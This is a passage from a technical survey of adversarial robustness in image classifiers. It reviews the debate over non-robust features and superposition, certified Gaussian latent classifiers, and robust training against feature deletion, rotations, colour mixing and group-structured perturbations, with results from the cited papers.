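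Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a problem with the random targets. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack restores a small correlation by moving the feature slightly towards the new label. A network could learn from this leakage without using any non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that leakage accounts for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. It cannot explain the result with fixed targets, because a change of 0.1 leaves the feature strongly correlated with the wrong class.

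The definition of a non-robust feature is also open to question. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, also by Goh, constructs one by adding a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one. The sum meets the definition because it predicts the label and an attack can reverse it, although the fragile part contains no information. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because every distribution has features that meet it. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition is too broad but reply that the experiment rules out Goh's construction, because an attack on such a sum would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the relabelled images would fail on normal ones. The difficulty hardly arises in the Gaussian problem, because the features are the axes of the cloud and their variances show how fragile they are.

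Wallace, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, sees the relabelling experiment as distillation, in which one network learns from another network's outputs. He showed that new networks can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels, such as the mistakes that a moderately accurate network makes on unperturbed images. If that network labels a horse on grass as a frog, a new network can still learn from the label that green backgrounds go with frogs. Engstrom and colleagues agree that this is distillation, but say that features are being distilled, as they had proposed. The new network can have a different architecture, so it is not copying the old one's weights. And if the perturbations contained only features that fail on real images, a network that learned them would fail on those images too.

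The later paper *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) accepts that the patterns are predictive and proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to artefacts of the dataset. The correlated example in the derivation of the best map has a similar structure. Both of its features are ordinary and fairly wide, and the fragile direction is the difference between them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) is more sceptical and argues that if noise-like patterns were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, which is harder than reaching high accuracy on one dataset.

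Other work looks for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap and changing one disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to adversarial examples.

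In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed superposition. For ResNet-18, a real image network, they report only that adversarial training changed superposition. This does not show whether superposition makes such networks fragile or adversarial training merely reduces both superposition and fragility. The Gaussian model has no superposition, because it has one dimension for each feature, but it is still vulnerable, so adversarial examples can occur without superposition.

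### Do learned representations look Gaussian?

The Gaussian analysis might still apply to the representations that a network computes from photographs, even though the pixels themselves do not form Gaussian clouds. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds a classifier on this idea by fitting one Gaussian per class to the outputs of an encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The classifier assigns each image to the class with the highest likelihood, adjusted for how common the class is. This rule extends the one from the two-cloud problem to many classes with different covariances.

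The rule has a certified radius, and no perturbation of the encoder's output within that radius can change the label. When two classes have the same covariance and are equally common, the radius is the exact distance from the decision boundary. Extending the certificate to pixels requires the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, which measures how much the encoder can magnify a small change near each image.

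On CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 90.1% clean accuracy and 78.2% certified accuracy at a Euclidean limit of 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the best of the earlier methods they list. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy is 45.7% at a limit of 1.0, well below the 67.0% of a much slower method based on diffusion models. Their certificates are not strict guarantees, because their method estimates the Lipschitz constant instead of bounding it. If the estimate is too low, the stated radius is too large.

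Emmanouilidis and colleagues took an encoder already trained to resist attacks and fine-tuned it with an objective that rewards Gaussian outputs with similar variance in all directions. Their results show that a representation can be made approximately Gaussian and still support accurate classification, but they don't show that ordinary representations are Gaussian.

The fitted distribution of the outputs has to be close to the true one for the guarantee to be useful. The theorem measures the mismatch between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, and allows certified accuracy to fall by up to $\sqrt{D/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 allows a loss of 100, so nothing is guaranteed.

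An attack on pixels would differ from the linear-map problem even if the representation were perfectly Gaussian. The attacker's limit applies to the image, and the encoder stretches small changes by different amounts and in different directions at each image. The ball of allowed perturbations therefore becomes a differently shaped region in the representation for each input, whereas the Gaussian analysis assumes the same Euclidean limit everywhere.

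## Robust training against deleted features, rotations and colour changes

Deleting a feature, turning a photograph and mixing its colours are also linear maps of the input. If an attack replaces the input $x$ with $Ax$, the perturbation is $(A - I)x$, and the matrix $A$ depends on the type of change:

- To delete features, $A$ is diagonal, with a 0 for each deleted feature and a 1 for every other.
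- To shift or rotate an image with linear interpolation, each row of $A$ computes a new pixel as a weighted average of up to four old ones. After a sideways shift of a quarter of a pixel, for example, each pixel has three quarters of its own value and a quarter of its neighbour's.
- To mix colour channels, $A$ applies the same $3 \times 3$ matrix to the red, green and blue values of every pixel.

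The linear-map adversary can use any matrix within its average budget, but these attackers have far fewer to choose from. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, $A$ has about 9.4 million entries, all determined by an angle and two shifts. These parameters are limited, but the size of the perturbation is not, and it can be large. If the left half of an image is black and the right half is white, shifting it three pixels to the right turns 96 pixels from white to black. The Euclidean length of that perturbation is 17, which is 34 times the usual limit of 0.5, although a person still sees the same picture.

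The attacker usually picks a new $A$ for each input. Because $A$ multiplies the input itself rather than its deviation from the class mean, these attacks can move the class means.

With an average budget, a rotation is a weak attack on the Gaussian model. Rotating the deviations of the running example by 15.3° uses the whole budget of 20 but raises the standard model's mean loss by only 0.29, compared with 1.32 for the best map. People study rotations because they happen in practice, such as when someone tilts a camera.

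### Deleted features

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained linear classifiers to work even after an adversary sets $K$ features of each input to zero. They had in mind cameras with dead pixels and spammers who stop using telltale words.

For a classifier with weights $w$, feature $j$ contributes $y\,w_j x_j$ to the score, and the classifier is right when the total score is positive. The worst deletion removes the $K$ largest contributions, so sorting the contributions finds it exactly. Suppose the contributions are 2, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4, which add up to 2.5. With $K = 1$, the adversary deletes the first feature and lowers the score to 0.5. The hinge loss, which is zero for scores of at least 1 and rises by one for each unit below that, increases from 0 to 0.5.

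Let $s_i$ be the sum of the $K$ largest contributions in training example $i$. The learner solves

$$\min_w \; \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + c\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i w^\top x_i + s_i\big),$$

where $c$ sets the weight of the loss relative to the penalty on large weights. The difficulty is that $s_i$ is itself a maximum over deletions, which changes with $w$. Linear-programming duality turns it into a minimum:

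$$s_i = \min_{z,\,u \ge 0}\; Kz + \sum_j u_j \quad\text{with}\quad z + u_j \ge y_i w_j x_{ij} \text{ for every } j .$$

In the example, $z = 0.6$ and $u_1 = 1.4$ give $s = 2$, the deleted contribution. The learner can now choose $w$, $z$ and $u$ together in a single quadratic program, which standard software solves exactly, so training needs no separate attack step. The program has a variable for every feature of every example, which limits it to roughly a thousand features and a thousand examples.

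Globerson and Roweis also considered an adversary that must delete the same features from every input, just as the linear-map adversary must use one matrix for all inputs. This restriction weakens the adversary but makes its best choice harder to compute, because the total loss is no longer a sum of separate problems that sorting can solve. Trying every set of features is infeasible, since there are about $2 \times 10^{22}$ ways to delete 10 of the 784 pixels in a small image of a digit. In the Gaussian problem, by contrast, restricting the adversary to a single matrix makes the problem easier.

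In the running example with class mean $(16, 5)$, deleting the same feature from all inputs lowers the standard model's accuracy from 92% to 84%. An adversary that chooses separately for each input deletes the feature with the larger contribution. The classifier is then right only if both features point to the correct class, which happens for 71% of inputs. Deleting one feature from all inputs does not change the mean likelihood loss, because zero is one standard deviation from the class mean, and the root-mean-square deviation of clean data is also one standard deviation. An adversary that maximises this loss would therefore gain nothing from that attack, even though it lowers accuracy by 8 points.

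Globerson and Roweis compared their method with a support vector machine, which minimises the same loss without deletions. They trained both to distinguish twelve pairs of easily confused digits from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using 50 images per digit. When they deleted up to 150 random pixels from the test images, the robust classifier's error grew more slowly. On a public collection of 4,601 emails, the robust classifier did better even without deletions, perhaps because the support vector machine overfitted the 50 training emails. On emails from one author's mailbox, the advantage lasted up to about 20 deleted words, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

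Training assumed worst-case deletions, but these tests used random ones, which affects the best value of $K$. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 deleted pixels, error was lowest when training assumed only 25 deletions. In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir approximate a similar problem with a linear program and also study a version in which examples arrive one at a time.

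### Finding the worst rotation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked image classifiers with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. A pixel at position $(p, q)$ from the centre moves to

$$\begin{pmatrix} p' \\ q' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} p \\ q \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \Delta p \\ \Delta q \end{pmatrix}.$$

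The new image depends linearly on the old pixel values but nonlinearly on the angle $\theta$, so the worst angle does not come from a linear equation, as the best $M$ did. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the worst rotation and shift in three ways. Grid search tests every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, which makes 775. The worst-of-ten attack draws ten random transformations and keeps the most damaging one. Gradient search adjusts the angle and the shifts over 200 steps to raise the loss. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks in percent. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

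| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as one randomly chosen rotation and shift. Gradient search works well on pixels, but the loss as a function of angle and shift has many low peaks where the search gets stuck. Grid search can also miss harmful transformations between its points, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than it finds. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that no part of the image was lost, grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so the corners that rotation cuts off do not explain the drop.

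Grids become impractical with more parameters. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) also allows shears of up to 20° and scaling each axis by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4. With six parameters in total, a grid of ten values each would have a million combinations. The paper instead uses evolution strategies, which draw random transformations near the worst one found so far. In the simplest version, the search radius grows by half after a draw finds a worse transformation and shrinks by about 10% otherwise. During training, the method stores the worst transformation for each image and starts from it in the next pass through the data.

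### Training on rotated images

The obvious defence is data augmentation, which randomly transforms each training image. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with worst-of-ten training, which draws ten transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This approximates the minimax problem and takes about six times as long as ordinary training. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on clean images and then under grid search.

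| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 / 26.0 | 92.6 / 2.8 | 76.0 / 31.4 |
| Random transformations | 99.5 / 95.8 | 90.0 / 58.9 | 66.0 / 32.9 |
| Worst of ten | 99.5 / 97.3 | 91.3 / 69.2 | 76.1 / 52.8 |

Worst-of-ten training lowers clean accuracy slightly or not at all. Engstrom and colleagues raised worst-case accuracy further by having the network classify several slightly transformed copies of each test image and take a majority vote. The highest worst-case accuracy they reached this way was 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

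Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, add a penalty when the network's output $f$ changes under a transformation. One version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + c\,\max_{x'}\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2^2\Big],$$

where $x'$ ranges over the transformed versions of $x$ and $c$ is the strength of the penalty. The second term does not involve the label and only asks for the same output on every version of an image. On CIFAR-10, adding a penalty of this kind to ordinary or adversarial training reduced the worst-case error by about 20%, which would take an error of 30% down to 24%. The resulting networks also beat architectures designed to handle rotations. A penalty on randomly drawn transformations was about as good as adversarial training without a penalty, and took much less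 computation.

Yang and colleagues also prove that robustness to transformations need not reduce accuracy. Suppose that every image belongs to exactly one set of transformed versions, and that all images in a set have the same label probabilities. A model can then give the same output for the whole set without losing information about the label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the most robust model is also the most accurate one on clean data. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed at varying angles, robust training improved clean accuracy.

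In the Gaussian problem, the sets of allowed perturbations are overlapping balls. A chain of these balls connects any two inputs, so a model whose output is constant on each ball would have the same output everywhere. Sets of small rotations can overlap too, since two turns of 30° make a turn of 60°, and enough of them turn a 6 into a 9. Yang and colleagues rule this out by assumption. In their experiments, however, they search up to 30° either way from each image's existing tilt, which may go beyond the sets in the theorem. The theorem shows that the trade-off can disappear, but it does not guarantee this for their trained networks.

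### Colour changes and the projected gradient

When a transformation has many parameters, random draws rarely find a harmful one, but small changes allow a direct calculation. For colour mixing, let $x_p$ be the three colour values at pixel $p$ and $g_p$ the gradient of the loss with respect to them. Mixing with a small matrix $C$ adds $Cx_p$ at every pixel and raises the loss by about $\sum_p g_p^\top C x_p$. If the limit is on the total squared change to the image, the best $C$ is proportional to

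$$\Big(\sum_p g_p x_p^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_p x_p x_p^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

provided that the image has enough different colours for the inverse to exist. These are the coefficients of a linear regression of the gradient on the colour, across the pixels of one image. The best single matrix for attacking a neural network with a small average budget came from the same kind of regression, across inputs instead of pixels.

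*Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations* (Luo, Mobahi and Bengio, 2020) uses this idea more generally, projecting the ordinary gradient onto a space of perturbations with the desired structure. The paper's colour changes may differ from pixel to pixel, with a penalty for altering edges. In one example, recolouring a picture of a toy cow reduced a network's confidence in the label "cow" from 87% to 61%.

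They also let every pixel move separately. An image of 224 × 224 pixels then has about 100,000 parameters, far too many for random draws. If the image moves right by $a_p$ at pixel $p$, the brightness there falls by $a_p$ times its horizontal slope. The change in the loss is therefore linear in the movements, and with penalties on their size and roughness the best ones are

$$a = -\frac1\alpha\,(I + \gamma P)^{-1} d .$$

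Here $d_p$ is the gradient of the loss times the brightness slope at pixel $p$, $\alpha$ sets how heavily movement is penalised, and the matrix $P$, with weight $\gamma$, penalises differences between neighbouring movements. Without $P$, adjacent pixels could move in opposite directions and break up the picture. The inverse matrix depends only on the image size and $\gamma$, so one can compute it once and reuse it for every image. Luo and colleagues wanted better accuracy on ordinary images, not resistance to an attacker, and they report that training on the altered images improved that accuracy.

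### Twenty-four transformations at once

In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang tested networks against 24 physical changes to photographs: geometric changes, noise, blur, changes in brightness and contrast, and simulated weather. For fixed parameters, about half of these are linear maps of the pixels, including the eight geometric changes and most kinds of blur. For each test image, the attack drew 50 random settings of one transformation and kept the worst. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without augmentation correctly classified 68.4% of clean images and, on average across the 24 attacks, 21.4% of attacked images.

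Their defence applies one randomly chosen transformation, with random settings, to each training image. This raised the average accuracy under attack to 50.0% and the clean accuracy to 71.8%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on a single random draw worked about as well as training on the worst of ten draws and took a sixth of the computation.

This seems to contradict Engstrom and colleagues, who found that random transformations hardly helped on ImageNet. Part of the difference is that their ordinary ImageNet network had already trained on randomly cropped images, which gives some protection against shifts. Their network trained without cropping had 35.5% accuracy under the worst-of-ten attack, compared with 50.6% for the one trained on random transformations. An attack with 50 draws may also overstate robustness, since their CIFAR-10 network trained on random transformations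 had 79.9% accuracy under worst-of-ten but only 58.9% under grid search. Neither point explains why random transformations lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet in one study and raised it in the other.

Robustness to one transformation carried over mainly to similar ones. On ImageNet, training against a single geometric transformation raised accuracy against the other geometric ones by 10 points on average, but changed accuracy against the other groups by −2 to +4 points. A network therefore has to be trained against every group it should withstand. When Sehwag and colleagues did this, they found little conflict between the groups.

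### When one kind of robustness costs another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotations can be mutually exclusive. In their model, an image has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. The strong feature follows $\mathcal{N}(y, 1/\alpha^2)$, where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal. Each weak feature follows $\mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1)$ with $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt d$, so the weak features carry little information individually but are informative together. The pixel attacker may change every feature by $2\eta$, enough to reverse the means of all the weak features. The spatial attacker may rearrange the image so that the strong feature moves to any of $N$ positions, as a small rotation or shift would.

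With $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 10{,}000$, each weak feature has a mean of only ±0.02, and the pixel attacker can change every feature by 0.04. One classifier might look only at the usual position of the strong feature, while another adds up the weak features outside the positions that the strong one can reach. Their accuracies, for $N = 49$, are:

| Classifier uses | Clean | Pixel attack | Spatial attack |
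|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 97.7% | 97.3% | Near 0% |
| The weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

The first classifier fails under the spatial attack because at least one of the 48 other arrangements almost certainly puts a weak feature of the wrong sign in the position the classifier uses. Both classifiers average about 50% over the two attacks, no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier has an average error of at least $\frac12 - O(1/\sqrt N)$. This bound is for large $N$, and the 49 positions that shifts of up to 3 pixels allow may be too few for it to be tight.

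The conflict is milder in real networks. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against pixel changes of up to 4/255, against rotations and shifts with the same limits as before, or against whichever of the two did more damage to each image. In the table, "either attack" means that the attacker may choose the more damaging one for each image.

| Trained against | Pixel attack | Rotation and shift | Either attack |
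|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes | 71.0% | about 9% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | about 83% | 0.0% |
| The worse of the two | – | – | 65.7% |

Without any conflict, a single network could reach 71.0% in the last column, and training for both falls about 5 points short of that. On MNIST it falls nearly 8 points short, reaching 83.8% instead of a possible 91.4%. The conflict is much weaker than in the toy model, where the two kinds of robustness are mutually exclusive.

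An attacker can lower accuracy further by combining rotations with pixel changes. Tramèr and Boneh split the limits between the two attacks, for example by allowing half the rotation and half the pixel change. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, even though the networks had been trained against both attacks separately.

Engstrom and colleagues also tested networks trained only against pixel changes. This training reduced accuracy under grid search from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST but increased it from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10. It gave little protection against rotations on either dataset. Sehwag and colleagues found less conflict between robustness to pixel changes and robustness to physical transformations than Tramèr and Boneh did. Adding pixel attacks to their training reduced robustness to the physical transformations by only 1 to 5 points and gave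 64% accuracy under pixel attack. Their pixel limit was 2/255, half that of Tramèr and Boneh on CIFAR-10, which may explain the difference.

In the running example, training against the linear map also conflicts slightly with training against deletion. For the mean $(16, 5)$, each feature contributes 1 to the standard model's average score. In the robust model, the first contributes 0.79 and the second 0.31, so training against the linear map makes the classifier rely more on one feature, which training against deletion discourages. This does not affect accuracy under deletion here, because with two features any two positive weights give the same 71%, but it reduces the average score that remains after the first feature is deleted from 1 to 0.31.

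### Perturbations that share a structure

The linear-map adversary computes the perturbations of all inputs from one matrix, so they are related. *Group-Structured Adversarial Training* (Farnia, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) relates them more loosely. It stacks the perturbations of a group of inputs as the rows of a matrix $D$ and considers three structures. In the first, all rows are equal, which gives a universal perturbation. In the second, the rows involve the same few features, so most columns of $D$ are zero. In the third, $D$ has low rank, so every row is a combination of a few patterns.

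If the perturbations come from a linear map $M$, then $D = VM^\top$, where the rows of $V$ are the deviations. The rank of $D$ cannot exceed that of $M$, and a diagonal $M$ with few nonzero entries perturbs only a few features. The best map in the running example uses 97% of its budget on one feature, so it is nearly low-rank and nearly sparse. However, a low-rank adversary has more freedom than a low-rank map, because it can choose how much of each pattern to add to each input, while the map computes these amounts from the deviation.

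Farnia and colleagues penalise the adversary for the size of $D$ and for departing from the chosen structure. When that structure is low rank, the second penalty is proportional to the sum of the singular values of $D$. The attack alternates between a gradient step that raises the loss and a step that subtracts a fixed amount from each singular value and sets any negative results to zero, which removes weak patterns. The learner then takes a gradient step on the perturbed group of inputs (200 in the experiments).

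This training gave 97.6% accuracy on MNIST and 75.2% on CIFAR-10 against universal perturbations, slightly higher than the 96.8% and 74.5% from ordinary adversarial training. It also did better against perturbations with few features or low rank. Each training step took at most 1.65 times as long as in ordinary adversarial training.

The main application is biology. Laboratories process samples in batches, which can shift all the measurements in a batch in the same way, so the shifts across many batches form a low-rank perturbation. Farnia and colleagues trained a network to recognise five types of cancer from the activity of 20,351 genes in 500 patients. On 300 other patients, it was as accurate as an ordinary network, at 84.3%, and it withstood simulated low-rank attacks better than networks with ordinary adversarial training. They also expect it to work better on data from new batches,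 but this test did not include measurements from another laboratory.
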